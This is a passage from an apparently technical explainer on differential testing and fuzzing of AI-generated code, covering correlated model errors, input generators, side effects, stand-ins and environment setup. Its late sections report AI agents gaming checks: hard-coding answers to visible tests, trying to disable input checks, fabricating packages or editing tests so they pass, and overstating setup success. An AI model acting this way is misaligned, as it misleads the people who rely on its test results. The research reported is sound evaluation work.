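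A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, which allowed two ways of comparing angles that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the required precision. Programs from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview used one, and the reference program used the other. Such a difference from the reference may be due more to the specification than to an error in the candidate.

Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues examined every possible group of three programs and took the majority's answer on each input. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The share that never failed rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their members were wrong on the same inputs.

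### Errors shared between models

The anti-missile program is a single task. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured shared failures on 224 contest problems, using twelve models and five programming languages. They first discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests.

If one program fails a of T tests and another fails b, they should share about ab/T failures by chance. For two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests, that is about 1.2. In practice, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than this on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on edge cases, such as the largest input that a problem allows. Some of this overlap arises because some tests are harder than others, but comparing two programs can't reveal a wrong output they share, whatever its cause. The overlap on edge cases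 is a particular problem because testers rely on unusual inputs to make programs disagree.

Taking a majority vote among five programs raised average reliability only from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and the share fell to 24% when all five programs came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed, so using several models varies the failures more than rewording the prompt does. However, groups from a single model were still more reliable, at 94%, so adding weaker models for variety can lower reliability overall.

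Models also share errors on tasks other than programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies developed them.

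For code, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models they tested had failure patterns less like those of other models, although programs from the same strong model still tended to fail the same tests. The studies measure different things, since two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs. It is therefore unclear whether better models will make more or fewer identical programming errors.

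Evidence from other fields gives little reason to assume that models from different companies make independent errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

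### Choosing the largest group

Samples can also help a tester choose which program to compare against. On a task with one right answer, all correct programs behave alike, while incorrect programs can differ from one another in many ways. A tester can therefore reasonably guess that the largest group of sampled programs that behave alike is correct.

DiffCodeGen, the system that He and colleagues built, makes the choice as follows.

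1. A model writes 18 programs for the task.
2. A fuzzer runs one of them for a minute and saves inputs that reach new parts of its code.
3. The system runs all the programs on the saved inputs. The distance between two programs is the share of inputs on which they behave differently.
4. A clustering algorithm uses these distances to divide the programs into two groups.
5. The system returns the most central program in the larger group, the one with the smallest total distance to the others.

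He and colleagues tested DiffCodeGen on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems. DiffCodeGen raised accuracy by 0.5 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the model, the method of producing varied programs and the version of the benchmark. GPT-4o mini improved the most, from 40.9% to 54.4%. GPT-5 nano, a stronger model, went from 82.5% to 87.1% on a newer set of problems.

They also tried replacing the clustering step with a model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which used the execution results to score each program from 1 to 10. The judge did about as well as clustering when the programs came from GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-5 nano. It did 4.4 points better when they came from the weaker GPT-4.1 nano, possibly because a stronger judge can recognise a mistake that most of a weaker model's programs share.

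Unlike DiffCodeGen, which always returns a program, Ravuri and Amarasinghe's functional clustering can return nothing. For each LiveCodeBench problem, they collected 50 programs from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku, and GPT-4o wrote the test inputs. They grouped programs that gave the same output on every input and used the largest group's share of the samples as a confidence score. If the score is below a chosen threshold, the system doesn't return a program.

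Without a threshold, the largest group was right on 49% of the problems, compared with 34% for an average sample. At least one sample was right on 67%, so the method failed to choose an available correct program on about one problem in six. With a threshold that kept the error rate to 2%, the system answered 36.8% of the problems that had a single valid output. With a stricter threshold, it made no errors but answered only 15.6%. Ravuri and Amarasinghe chose these thresholds using results from the same benchmark, so the error rates could be higher on new problems.

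They also derive a bound on how often a group that is below the threshold will appear to be above it, and this bound shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows. But it concerns only how common a behaviour is among the model's programs, not whether that behaviour is correct. If 80% of a model's programs misread the task in the same way, more samples will only make the estimate of 80% more precise.

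Such misreadings accounted for all four confident errors on HumanEval. After Ravuri and Amarasinghe added one clarifying sentence to each task, the model produced correct programs with high confidence. On LiveCodeBench, they attributed 14 failures to an overlooked constraint and 17 to an unsuitable algorithm. In another 52, the program was too slow, which comparing outputs is not designed to catch.

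Ravuri and Amarasinghe found that the remaining serious mistakes usually came from one model settling on a flawed interpretation. Mixing models tends to split the vote in such cases, and the system then gives no answer. This safeguard would not work against the circle mistake in Ron and colleagues' experiment, because it appeared in programs from four of the five agent systems.

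## Generating inputs that expose a difference

Even with the right reference program, differential testing exposes a difference only if at least one test input makes the two programs behave differently.

1. Work out which inputs are valid.
2. Write an input generator that produces them.
3. Vary the inputs, favouring those that execute code no earlier input has reached.
4. Run both programs and save any counterexample. If there is none, use the results to choose the next inputs.

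### Valid inputs

Suppose the reference program is a binary search. It takes a sorted list and a target number, looks at the middle item, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. It returns the target's position, or −1 if the target is missing. The candidate program checks the items one at a time from the start.

The candidate and the reference always agree on a sorted list with no repeated numbers. But on the list `[3, 1, 2]` with target 3, the candidate returns position 0, while the reference looks at the middle item, 1, moves right and returns −1. Reporting this difference would be a false alarm, because an unsorted list is not a valid input for a binary search.

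Suppose the generator sorts its lists but picks each target at random from the first billion integers. The target is almost never in the list, so a candidate that always returned −1 would pass almost every test. This would be a false pass, because the generator rarely produces inputs on which the programs differ.

A generator can cause a false alarm by producing an invalid input. It causes a false pass if it cannot produce any of the valid inputs on which the programs differ. Making the generator stricter helps prevent false alarms but can cause false passes. *AutoCode* (2025) therefore uses separate programs for the two risks in its system for writing programming contest problems. A generator produces many kinds of input to catch more wrong solutions, and a validator removes malformed inputs that would make correct solutions fail.

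A loose definition of valid input can produce more false alarms than a tester could sort through. In *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*, Allamanis and Yin (2025) compared model-written Python functions with a benchmark's reference solutions. One of their methods generated random inputs using only the functions' type annotations. Of the functions that had passed the benchmark's unit tests, this method reported 72% as different from the reference. Many of these differences were spurious, because a type annotation can specify a list of strings but usually can't express a rule such as "the list must be sorted".

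Contest problems state the rules for valid inputs in words, and these rules can be complicated. For example, a program that orders tasks by their dependencies needs dependencies without a cycle. If A must come before B and B before A, no valid order exists, and correct programs may behave differently. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that invalid test inputs were one of the main causes of wrong verdicts in CodeContests, a large dataset of contest problems. Many of that dataset's tests came from mutating existing inputs, which often breaks such rules.

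Wang and colleagues had one AI agent write a generator for each problem and another write a validator. The validator reports which rule an input breaks, and the first agent uses the report to repair the generator. A generator can also produce inputs too large for a model to write out directly, such as a graph with a million points. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) likewise has a model write a validation function rather than judge each input itself.

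A validator may also be wrong. The mistake is obvious if the validator rejects the sample inputs in the problem statement, but if the agent overlooked a rule, Wang and colleagues have no automatic way to notice, and some invalid inputs get through.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

A valid input may still execute only the most common path through a program. Coverage-guided fuzzing searches for inputs that reach other paths. The fuzzer keeps a pool of inputs. It repeatedly picks one, changes some of its bytes and runs the program on the result while recording which branches execute. If the changed input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer adds it to the pool. Otherwise it discards the input.

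For example, a file compressed with bzip2 starts with the letters `BZh`. Three random bytes match those letters about once in 17 million attempts. But if the program checks the letters one at a time, an input that starts with `B` makes it take a new branch, so the fuzzer saves that input and then only has to find the `Z`.

Small changes to bytes are much less useful for inputs with a complicated structure, such as programs, because most changes make the input malformed. A generator can avoid this by translating bytes into valid inputs, as Vikram and Padhye explain in *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026). When the generator must make a choice, such as the length of a list, it uses the value of the next few bytes. The same bytes always produce the same input, and changing them produces another well-formed one. However, changing an early byte can alter every later choice, so a small mutation may produce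 a completely different input.

A strong generator may not need coverage guidance from a fuzzer. Vikram and Padhye gave agents running Claude Opus 4.5 up to an hour per program to read the code of seven Java programs and write a generator for each. On four of the seven, the agents' generators reached significantly more branches than human-written ones. Coverage guidance improved the human-written generators by 40% on average but made no significant difference to the agents' generators. For instance, the human-written generator for bzip2 data produced random bytes, while the agents' generators wrote the header and internal tables correctly from the start.

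The agents did badly on a library that reads compiled Java classes. They assembled the class files byte by byte, and the library often rejected the results immediately. Coverage was 54% lower than with the human-written generator, which used the library's own functions to build valid classes.

Other agents kept their inputs valid by making them less varied. One generator for a compiler wrote functions that always returned a simple constant, which guaranteed the correct type but left more complex expressions untested. Some agents testing a JavaScript compiler simplified their generated programs so that more would compile, and coverage fell.

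A fuzzer that compares two programs should track coverage in both, since a special case may exist in only one of them. Even full coverage does not guarantee that the inputs will reveal a difference. The two deduplication functions in the first section contain no branches, so the input `[1, 2]` runs all of their code, but both return the same list.

### A generator written by a model

The tool in *DIFUZZI*, from October 2026, combines a model-written generator with a coverage-guided fuzzer. The user supplies a reference program, one or more candidates, at least one example input and, optionally, a description of the task. A model then writes a generator that turns the fuzzer's bytes into inputs for the reference. For a binary search, the model wrote a generator that makes sorted lists of distinct integers and either picks the target from the list or chooses it independently.

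Before fuzzing begins, the tool checks three things:

1. The generator compiles and has the required structure.
2. It turns each of 100 random byte strings into an input without an error or a timeout.
3. The reference program finishes normally on each of those inputs.

If a check fails, the model uses the error messages and failing examples to repair the generator. After three unsuccessful attempts, the tool stops without giving a verdict.

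The third check is only a rough test of validity. A binary search finishes normally on an unsorted list, so a generator that doesn't sort its lists could pass. It can also exclude valid inputs. If a function should stop with an error when a withdrawal exceeds the account balance, the tool would treat such a withdrawal as invalid, and the repaired generator might never test whether the candidate also stops. In the experiments, only 8 of about 459,000 inputs made a reference program fail. This suggests most inputs were valid, but also that the tests almost never covered cases in which the reference should stop with an error.

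Once the generator passes, the fuzzer runs both programs on the same inputs, using the code coverage of both to guide its search. By default, it stops after 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds. The similarity score is the share of inputs on which the programs give the same output or both fail. A score of 1 means the tool found no difference.

Lower scores depend on the input generator as well as the programs. In the binary search example, a candidate that always returns −1 scores about 0.5 if half of the targets are in the list, but nearly 1 if almost none are.

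The evaluation used 500 pairs of Python or Java programs from five benchmarks, with 50 tasks from each. Each reference program was paired with two candidates, a copy with a single small edit and a solution written independently by a person or by the model Qwen 2.5 Coder. Three model judges scored the similarity of the same pairs from 0 to 1 and proposed counterexamples for those they judged different.

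| | DIFUZZI | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen 2.5 Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with measured similarity, all pairs | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Non-equivalent pairs detected, single edit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Non-equivalent pairs detected, independently written | 92% | 82% | 75% | 51% |
| Valid counterexamples, single edit | 100% | 93% | 90% | 43% |
| Valid counterexamples, independently written | 100% | 86% | 72% | 11% |

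The judges nearly matched the tool at detecting single edits, possibly because they had seen similar edits in training. They were much less reliable on independently written programs, which differ in many harmless ways. *DIFUZZI* doesn't report how often the judges correctly recognized equivalent pairs, so a judge that rarely gave a score of exactly 1 could have a high detection rate without being accurate.

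The tool reports an input as a counterexample only after seeing the two outputs differ. This does not guarantee that the input obeys the rules of the task. Running the judges' proposed inputs would also have exposed the ones that did not make the outputs differ.

Kimi K2.5, the best of the three judges, also wrote the tool's generators. It was therefore more useful for generating tests than for predicting their results. None of the judges was among the strongest models of late 2026, and a stronger judge might narrow the gap.

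The comparison also favours a tool that runs the code, because the "measured similarity" is the share of a benchmark's own tests on which the two programs agree, and the tool estimates almost the same quantity with different inputs. Two programs that agreed on every benchmark test counted as equivalent even if they differed on other inputs. Tests for 200 of the pairs came from CodeContests, where Wang and colleagues had found many invalid inputs.

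Even by this measure, the tool missed 8% of the non-equivalent pairs of independently written programs. On average, its inputs executed 96% of the branches in the Python reference programs and 99% in the Java ones, so high coverage didn't prevent these misses.

### Rewrites that pass the existing tests

Programmers often check a refactoring by running the project's existing tests. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how many behaviour changes these tests miss. They asked each of six models to speed up 364 Python programs and, separately, to simplify them, which produced 4,368 rewrites. Their prompt included an instruction to return the original program if the model could not change it safely.

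The comparison used a less automated version of the same method. In an earlier study, *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2025), GPT-4 had inferred the rules for valid inputs, including relationships between arguments, and people had checked them. A fuzzer then generated 2,000 inputs for each function and 1,000 for each complete program. One difference in output was enough to classify a rewrite as non-equivalent.

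Dristi and Dwyer removed rewrites that timed out or failed to compile, leaving 3,538. Of these, 933, or 26%, behaved differently from the original. The share ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral, Mistral's open model. The models' overall failure rate was higher than 26%, because a rewrite that does not compile also fails to preserve behaviour. All six models are old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

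Of the 933 non-equivalent rewrites, 202 (22%) passed the benchmarks' existing tests. Having more tests did not necessarily help. MBPP averages 3 tests per problem and APPS averages 21, but the tests in each missed about 22% of the non-equivalent rewrites. APPS programs are longer and may need more tests, but Dristi and Dwyer also suspect that many of the APPS tests follow the same paths through the code.

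A mistake in the input rules could inflate these figures, because the same rules apply to all 12 rewrites of a program. If the rules allowed an invalid input, several harmless rewrites could appear non-equivalent. The manual checks make this less likely, but *DIFUZZI* replaces them with automatic ones.

### Searching with a model that reads both programs

Some differences are easy to see in the code but hard to reach with random inputs. In one pair of contest programs, the first accepts a string of up to 50 characters and the second accepts only up to 49, so they differ only when the length is 50. A generator that picks lengths up to a million would almost never produce a string of that length, but a model that reads both programs can produce one deliberately.

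The pair comes from *Mokav* (Etemadi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024), an early system for this kind of search. Mokav shows a model both programs and an example input on which they agree. The model proposes new inputs, and the system runs both programs on them. If the outputs still match, the system gives the model the results, along with any internal variable that took different values in the two programs, and the model tries again.

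Etemadi and colleagues tested Mokav on 1,535 pairs of contest submissions, each consisting of a programmer's last wrong answer and first accepted answer to the same problem. Using GPT-3.5, Mokav found an input that exposed a difference between the two programs for 59% of the pairs after one round and 82% after ten. A simpler method that showed the model only one of the programs and asked for 100 inputs at once did so for 37%. Pynguin, a conventional test generator, did so for 5%.

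Mokav's success rate fell from 82% to 26% without the example input and the information from running it, mainly because the model lacked information about the format of a valid input, such as whether to supply text or numbers, and how many values.

No version of Mokav found an input that separated one pair of programs, which differed only in whether they used `int(n / k)` or `int(n // k)`. In Python, the first expression divides using floating-point numbers, which cannot represent every large integer exactly, while the second uses exact integer division. If n is 9,007,199,254,740,993 and k is 1, the first expression gives a result that is 1 too small. Recognising that large numbers might matter is easier than working out which one to try, so a model could write code that tests many of them instead of picking one.

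ProbeGen, the system that Allamanis and Yin built at Google DeepMind, has a language model read both programs and write a short Python generator, which may produce many inputs in a loop. The system runs both programs on these inputs, returns the outputs to the model and asks for another generator if the outputs all match. The search starts with three separate attempts and can continue for up to four rounds, with at most 21 calls to the model. Allamanis and Yin found that further rounds of feedback generally helped more than extra independent attempts, although making some independent attempts kept the model from repeating the same idea.

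ProbeGen was tested on about 10,000 model-written solutions to a Python benchmark. It found a difference from the reference in 24.3% of the solutions that had passed the benchmark's unit tests. These results do not show how often models make errors in normal use, because the prompts asked the models to answer as anyone from a "careless" beginner to an expert in order to produce varied mistakes.

ProbeGen's 24.3% rejection rate excludes differences that a second model judged unimportant. Without this filter, ProbeGen would have rejected 43% of the solutions. Allamanis and Yin checked a sample of the remaining counterexamples by hand and judged 77% genuine, which reduces the estimate to 18.7%.

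Many of the discarded differences came from inputs that broke an unstated rule, such as a negative number of students. The model usually tried these inputs only after several rounds of ordinary ones had failed to reveal a difference between the programs. Repeatedly asking the model for a difference therefore encourages false alarms when the programs agree on all sensible inputs. In one case, the model tried and failed to disable the code that checked its inputs' types.

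Whether an input is valid sometimes depends on how people will use the program. One task was to count how often a string occurs in a text, ignoring case. ProbeGen's first three rounds found no difference between the reference and a model-written solution. In the fourth, it tried the Greek capital sigma, Σ, whose lower-case form is σ, or ς at the end of a word. The solution converted whole strings to lower case, so `ΣΣ` became `σς`. The reference converted one character at a time and got `σσ`. When counting `ΣΣ` in `ΣΣΣΣ`, the solution returned 1 and the reference returned 3. The difference hardly matters for a student exercise, but it could be a serious bug in software that handles Greek text.

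Directed search also passes some faulty programs. The unit tests found faults in 12.5% of the solutions for which ProbeGen found no counterexample. Because running existing tests uses far fewer resources than calling a model, Allamanis and Yin recommend running them first and using ProbeGen only on programs that pass.

In a large project, even reaching the changed code can be difficult. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) compares a project before and after a pull request, a proposed change to its code. It traces backwards from each changed function to functions that users of the project can call, and tells the model how to call them. After each round, it marks the changed lines that no test has executed and asks the model for tests that reach them. It runs every test twice on each version and discards tests whose results differ between runs on the same version.

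Hu and colleagues tested DiffTestGen on 463 pull requests from four Python projects and exposed a difference in 78% of them. On the 439 that they also used to evaluate the earlier system Testora, DiffTestGen found differences in 350 and Testora in 251. A version of Testora that wrote more than four times as many tests as DiffTestGen found differences in only 277. Adding only information about how to reach the changed code raised Testora's result to 330, while adding only feedback on unexecuted lines raised it to 261. For one single-line change, every test from both versions of Testora failed because it could not import the function.

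DiffTestGen cost about four cents per pull request with GPT-5 mini. Most pull requests are meant to change behaviour, so exposing a difference does not usually mean finding a bug. DiffTestGen alone found a difference in 70 pull requests, and Hu and colleagues confirmed that five of these had introduced a bug.

### A compiler that passed its test suite

A large set of fixed tests can also miss bugs that a random generator finds quickly. In early 2026, Carlini's agents wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines. It passed 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites that Carlini tried, including the demanding GCC torture test suite, and it could compile the Linux kernel and the game Doom.

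An early report on GitHub nevertheless found that the compiler silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 programs from Csmith, the generator of random C programs described earlier, and for 5 of 101 from a similar generator, YARPGen. Regehr (2026), whose research group created both generators, then investigated the compiler. A tester using Csmith has to compare two compilers, or two modes of the same compiler, to find wrong code, but YARPGen can predict what each of its programs should print.

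Regehr ran YARPGen until it exposed a bug, used another tool to shorten the failing program to a few lines, and asked OpenAI's Codex agent to fix the compiler. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 programs from YARPGen and about 200,000 from Csmith exposed no further bugs. Regehr had found all 11 bugs without Csmith, so the two generators probably expose many of the same mistakes.

Most of the bugs were basic errors in handling C's number types. In one, the compiler treated every unsigned 32-bit number as if it fit in a signed one, whose maximum is 2,147,483,647, and could use the wrong method to divide larger values. A fixed test would miss this bug unless it happened to divide a large enough number in a way that triggered it. A random generator tries many combinations of types, values and operations without anyone having to think of each one.

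In a later post, *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (Regehr, 2026), Regehr puts the total at 34 such bugs "within easy reach" and argues that the compiler would not have had them if its agents had tested their work with Csmith and YARPGen from the start. Fixed tests are also weak when an agent can see them. Regehr has seen models write the answers to specific tests into a program, a shortcut that fails when every run uses new inputs.

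Invalid input was a problem in this case too. One failing program had a defined meaning when YARPGen generated it, but shortening it introduced an operation whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined. Codex then tried to fix behaviour that was not wrong, and Regehr had to discard the change. A tester should therefore check a counterexample's validity again after shortening it.

The 400,000 clean tests cover only the parts of C that the two generators produce, and Regehr expects more bugs in the rest of the compiler. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) report that after Csmith had almost stopped finding bugs in the established compilers GCC and LLVM, other methods found large numbers of them. Csmith's built-in biases had kept it from exercising some parts of those compilers. When a generator stops finding differences, switching to one with different biases may be more useful than running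 many more inputs from the first.

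## Side effects and code that cannot be run on its own

The comparison in the first section looks only at what the two duplicate-removing functions return. Here is another candidate for the same reference.

```python
def candidate(xs):
    xs[:] = dict.fromkeys(xs)
    return list(xs)
```

The candidate returns the right list every time, so the loop in the first section would never report a difference. But it overwrites the caller's list. Suppose the caller counts duplicates by subtracting the length of the result from the length of the original list. For `[1, 1, 2]`, the count is 1 with the reference and 0 with this candidate.

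A harness can catch this by giving each program its own copy of the input and comparing the copies afterwards. The reference's copy is still `[1, 1, 2]`, while the candidate's is `[1, 2]`. Without separate copies, as in the first section's loop, both functions receive the same list, and the check would only compare that list with itself.

### Observed channels

Whether two programs count as equivalent depends on which channels the harness observes. They are equivalent relative to a set of channels if they behave identically on those channels for every valid input. Adding a channel can reveal a difference but never removes one. For example, two functions that always return the same value but leave their arguments in different states are equivalent if the harness observes only the return value, but not if it also observes the arguments.

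| Channel | A difference that return values can miss | What the harness has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output | A warning no longer appears | Capture the text |
| Errors | The program stops with a different type of error | Catch the error and record its type |
| Arguments | The program reorders the caller's list | Copy the arguments and compare the copies afterwards |
| Files | The program leaves a temporary file behind | Compare the folders afterwards |
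| Database | The program updates one row too many | Compare the tables afterwards |
| Network | The program sends a request twice | Intercept and log the requests |

Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*, give an example of the last kind. A payment function asks a bank to authorise a charge, making up to three attempts if the bank's service times out. The faulty version does not stop after a success. If the first request times out and the second succeeds, both versions return "true", but the faulty one sends a third request. Only a check on the number of requests distinguishes them. In *Understanding and Characterizing Mock Assertions in Unit Tests* (2025), ordinary checks on results missed half of the faults caught by checks like this one, on calls to other components.

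Comparing every side effect would cause false alarms, since two programs may differ harmlessly in how they word a log message or the order in which they query a database. The useful side effects to compare are the ones that users or other programs depend on.

### Snapshots

When code changes files or databases, the harness can save the starting state, run the reference, save the result, restore the starting state and run the candidate. It then compares the two final states. Containers, which package a program with its own file system, make restoring easier. *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that installs software projects. The agent takes a snapshot of its container before a risky step and can return to any earlier snapshot if the step causes trouble later.

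The main drawback is time, because a harness that restores a large database before every run can try far fewer inputs than one that calls a pure function. Comparing final states also misses whatever happened during the run. A program that deletes a file and then writes it back leaves the same final state as one that never touched it, but a crash between those two steps would lose the file.

The starting state is part of the input. For example, the Django patch described earlier clears a cache only for the default database, so it leaves the wrong final state only if the test project has a second database.

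### Stand-ins for outside services

Restoring a snapshot does not cancel a payment or recall an email. For actions like these, testers usually replace the outside service with a stand-in, which is code that returns prepared responses and can log the requests it receives. Programmers call stand-ins mocks or stubs, depending on what they do. Stand-ins are fast and harmless, and they can produce events that are hard to arrange with the real service, such as a timeout on the first request only.

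The prepared responses reflect what somebody believes about the service, and those beliefs can be wrong. Zhang (2026), in *MIRAGE*, uses a test system whose payment service declines any charge above $100. Suppose a tester's stand-in approves every charge. The reference ships an order only if the service approves the payment, while the candidate ships it whenever the service replies. For an order of $100.01, both programs receive an approval and ship the goods, so the test passes. The real service would decline the charge, and the candidate would ship the goods without payment.

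A service's responses are inputs to the programs being compared, just as their arguments are. If the stand-in for a payment service never declines a payment, the tests omit a whole class of valid inputs, and the remedy is to vary the responses. *Regimes* (2026), which describes an automated loop for improving an AI system, recommends making stand-ins at least as messy as what they replace. The loop's test suite had passed despite four faults in the loop. In those tests, the stand-in for the model that proposes changes supplied only well-formed proposals. But if a stand-in gives a response that the real service never would, any resulting difference between the programs is a false alarm.

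Comparing two programs does not protect against this mistake, because both receive the same misleading response. Ordinary tests have the same problem. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) reports four features that passed every test and then failed in use. One relied on a language model, and its output was empty because the model's response exceeded a length limit. The tests had missed this because they used a stand-in for the model that never returned a truncated response.

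AI agents use stand-ins more often than people do. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1.2 million code changes made in 2025. When coding agents changed tests, they added stand-ins 36% of the time, compared with 26% for other changes to tests. Hora and Robbes suggest that tests with stand-ins may be easier to generate but worse at checking real interactions. They also warn that a stand-in can become outdated as the real code changes.

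Passing tests are weak evidence that a stand-in behaves like the real service. Ning and colleagues removed the stand-ins from 165 sets of Java and Python tests and asked models and agents to write new ones. With one agent, mini-SWE-agent, 96% of the Python test cases passed, but the prepared responses in its stand-ins scored only 49 out of 100 for agreement with the reference tests. The score requires an exact match, so it may penalise some reasonable alternatives.

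A language model can also simulate the service while the test runs. Zhang's system does this, taking 1.5 to 3 seconds per request. In 93% of scenarios, the system reproduced the values that the calling program relies on when it was given the service's source code. Without the source code, this fell to 18%. Two stronger models fixed only 11 of the 90 scenarios that the original model had failed without the source code, so the main obstacle was missing information. Using this method to check a model's judgement makes the verdict depend again on a model's prediction of what code would do, although the prediction is now about the service instead of the two programs.

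### Recorded interactions and copied traffic

Recording real interactions avoids guessing the responses. The harness runs the reference with the real service and saves each request and response. When the candidate makes the same request, the harness returns the saved response. The tester must be able to run the service at least once. Ning and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 83% of tests with stand-ins exist because the real component is unavailable, unreliable or hard to set up.

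A recording contains no response to a request that the reference never made, so if the candidate combines two database queries into one, the harness can only report a difference, which may be a false alarm. Replaying can also hide a fault. Suppose the reference saves an address and reads it back, while the candidate never saves it. The candidate still receives the recorded address when it reads, so the two return values match. The harness has to compare the requests as well to detect the missing save.

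Recordings also tend to cover ordinary use. In Zhang's 110 scenarios, replay reproduced the values that callers rely on at most 1% of the time. That figure is unusually low because most of the recordings lacked response content, and many scenarios were designed to test errors and limits that the recordings did not cover. A more sophisticated method that adapted real recorded responses still reached only 7%.

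Copied production traffic provides a larger and more current set of inputs. A router sends each real request to both versions of a system, returns the reference's response to the user, and compares the candidate's response with it before discarding the candidate's. Nobody has to invent inputs, but rare requests may not arrive during the test. The method also doubles the computing work and exposes users' data to an untested program. To avoid charging a customer or sending a message twice, the candidate needs its own copy of the database and stand-ins for outside services. If the copy drifts from the original, the two versions will give different responses for reasons unrelated to their code.

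### Running a function inside its own repository

Many functions in large projects have few side effects but still cannot run alone, because they need the project's other code, its data types or files in a certain layout. *DIFUZZI* handles only self-contained programs. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) describes R2E, which tests a candidate function alongside the original in the original's repository.

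1. R2E installs the repository, picks a function and collects the other functions and global variables on which it depends.
2. A language model reads this code and writes a harness. The harness creates whatever the function needs, such as files or objects, and calls the function on several inputs.
3. R2E first runs the harness with the original function in both roles. If the harness crashes or reports a difference, R2E discards it.
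4. The remaining harnesses run each candidate and the original on the same inputs and compare the results.

Jain and colleagues installed 429 Python repositories, some of them partly by hand. They excluded functions that used graphics processors or cloud services, among others, which left 2,073 candidates. When GPT-4-Turbo saw only the code that a function depended on, about half of the harnesses it wrote worked. Fewer worked when it saw only the function, and the share was 32% for functions that depended on other files. They then kept functions whose tests reached most of their branches and inspected them by hand, which left 246 functions from 137 repositories in the final benchmark. GPT-4-Turbo is several generations old, and newer models would probably write more usable harnesses.

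A quarter of the errors in the failed harnesses came from the comparison, which reported a difference between a function and an identical copy. This can happen when a function returns a complex object, because Python may treat two objects with the same contents as unequal. In that case, the harness has to compare the relevant parts of each object.

Running the original against itself exposes such false alarms but not false passes, because a harness that compared nothing would also pass this check. One of Jain's examples tests a function that lists the radio-signal recordings in a folder. The harness creates a temporary folder of recordings, calls the candidate, calls the original on the same folder and compares the two lists. If the candidate deleted a recording before making its list, the original would not find that recording either, and the lists would match. The candidate and the original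 need separate copies of their input, like the functions at the start of this section.

Jain also describes a way to get realistic inputs for functions deep inside a program. Syzygy, a system that translates C into Rust, runs the whole C program and turns what it observes into equivalence tests for the individual functions. This avoids most invalid inputs, because each function is tested on arguments that the program passes to it. But the tests miss any valid arguments that did not occur in the observed runs. Syzygy's developers used it to translate Zopfli, a compression library with 3,000 lines of C, and compared the finished translation with the original on a million inputs.

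### How often setup succeeds

All of this assumes that somebody can get the project running. AI agents can now do much of that work, though how much depends on the code and on what counts as success. Zhou and colleagues used ordinary Python projects. *RAT* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) did too, and also covered four other languages. *EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) included scientific software. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used published research code, some of which needs a graphics processor, a custom Linux kernel or tools more than a decade old.

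| Study | Projects | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 100 in Python | One AI agent looks for setup faults, and another confirms none | 92%, compared with 73% for Claude Code |
| Huang and colleagues | Python projects from a set of over 2,500 | Measured as the share of unit tests that pass | 63% with DeepSeek-V3, 87% with GPT-5.2 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 54 in seven languages | The environment builds and runs | 81% on average, compared with 44% for Codex and Claude Code |
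| Wang and colleagues | 51 from research papers | A shortened version of the paper's experiment gives the expected output | 8% to 51%, depending on the model |

Specialised agents are also improving on older benchmarks. On one set of 50 projects, ExecutionAgent (2025) succeeded with 33, and *HerAgent* (2026) reports success with 41.

An agent's own report of success is less reliable. Zhou and colleagues found that the success rates based on three setup tools' own signals were 23 to 52 percentage points higher than those from an independent check. With one tool, 90% of projects passed a check that only read the code for missing packages, but only 38% passed when the checking agent tried to load the packages. In *DeployBench*, 102 of the 181 failures occurred because the agent stopped too soon, often after a test that was easier than the real task.

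A broken environment can cause a false pass. If a package is missing, both programs may stop with the same error on every input, and a harness that treats matching errors as agreement will find no difference. The tester should first confirm that the reference gives a known result on at least one input. Cheng and colleagues also warn that a project may silently skip tests when an optional package is missing.

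Agents may also fabricate software they cannot install. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, built four small projects that each needed an unobtainable package, for example one on a private server. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake package or changed the tests. The SetupX agent, running a Qwen model, did this in all 16 runs without a rule against it and in 15 of 24 runs with one. A simpler agent never did so in 16 runs when it had both a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. Regehr has seen similar behaviour from coding agents, which may rewrite a missing tool from scratch. A differential test may therefore run with a fake package that the tester did not choose and may not know about.

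### What stays out of reach

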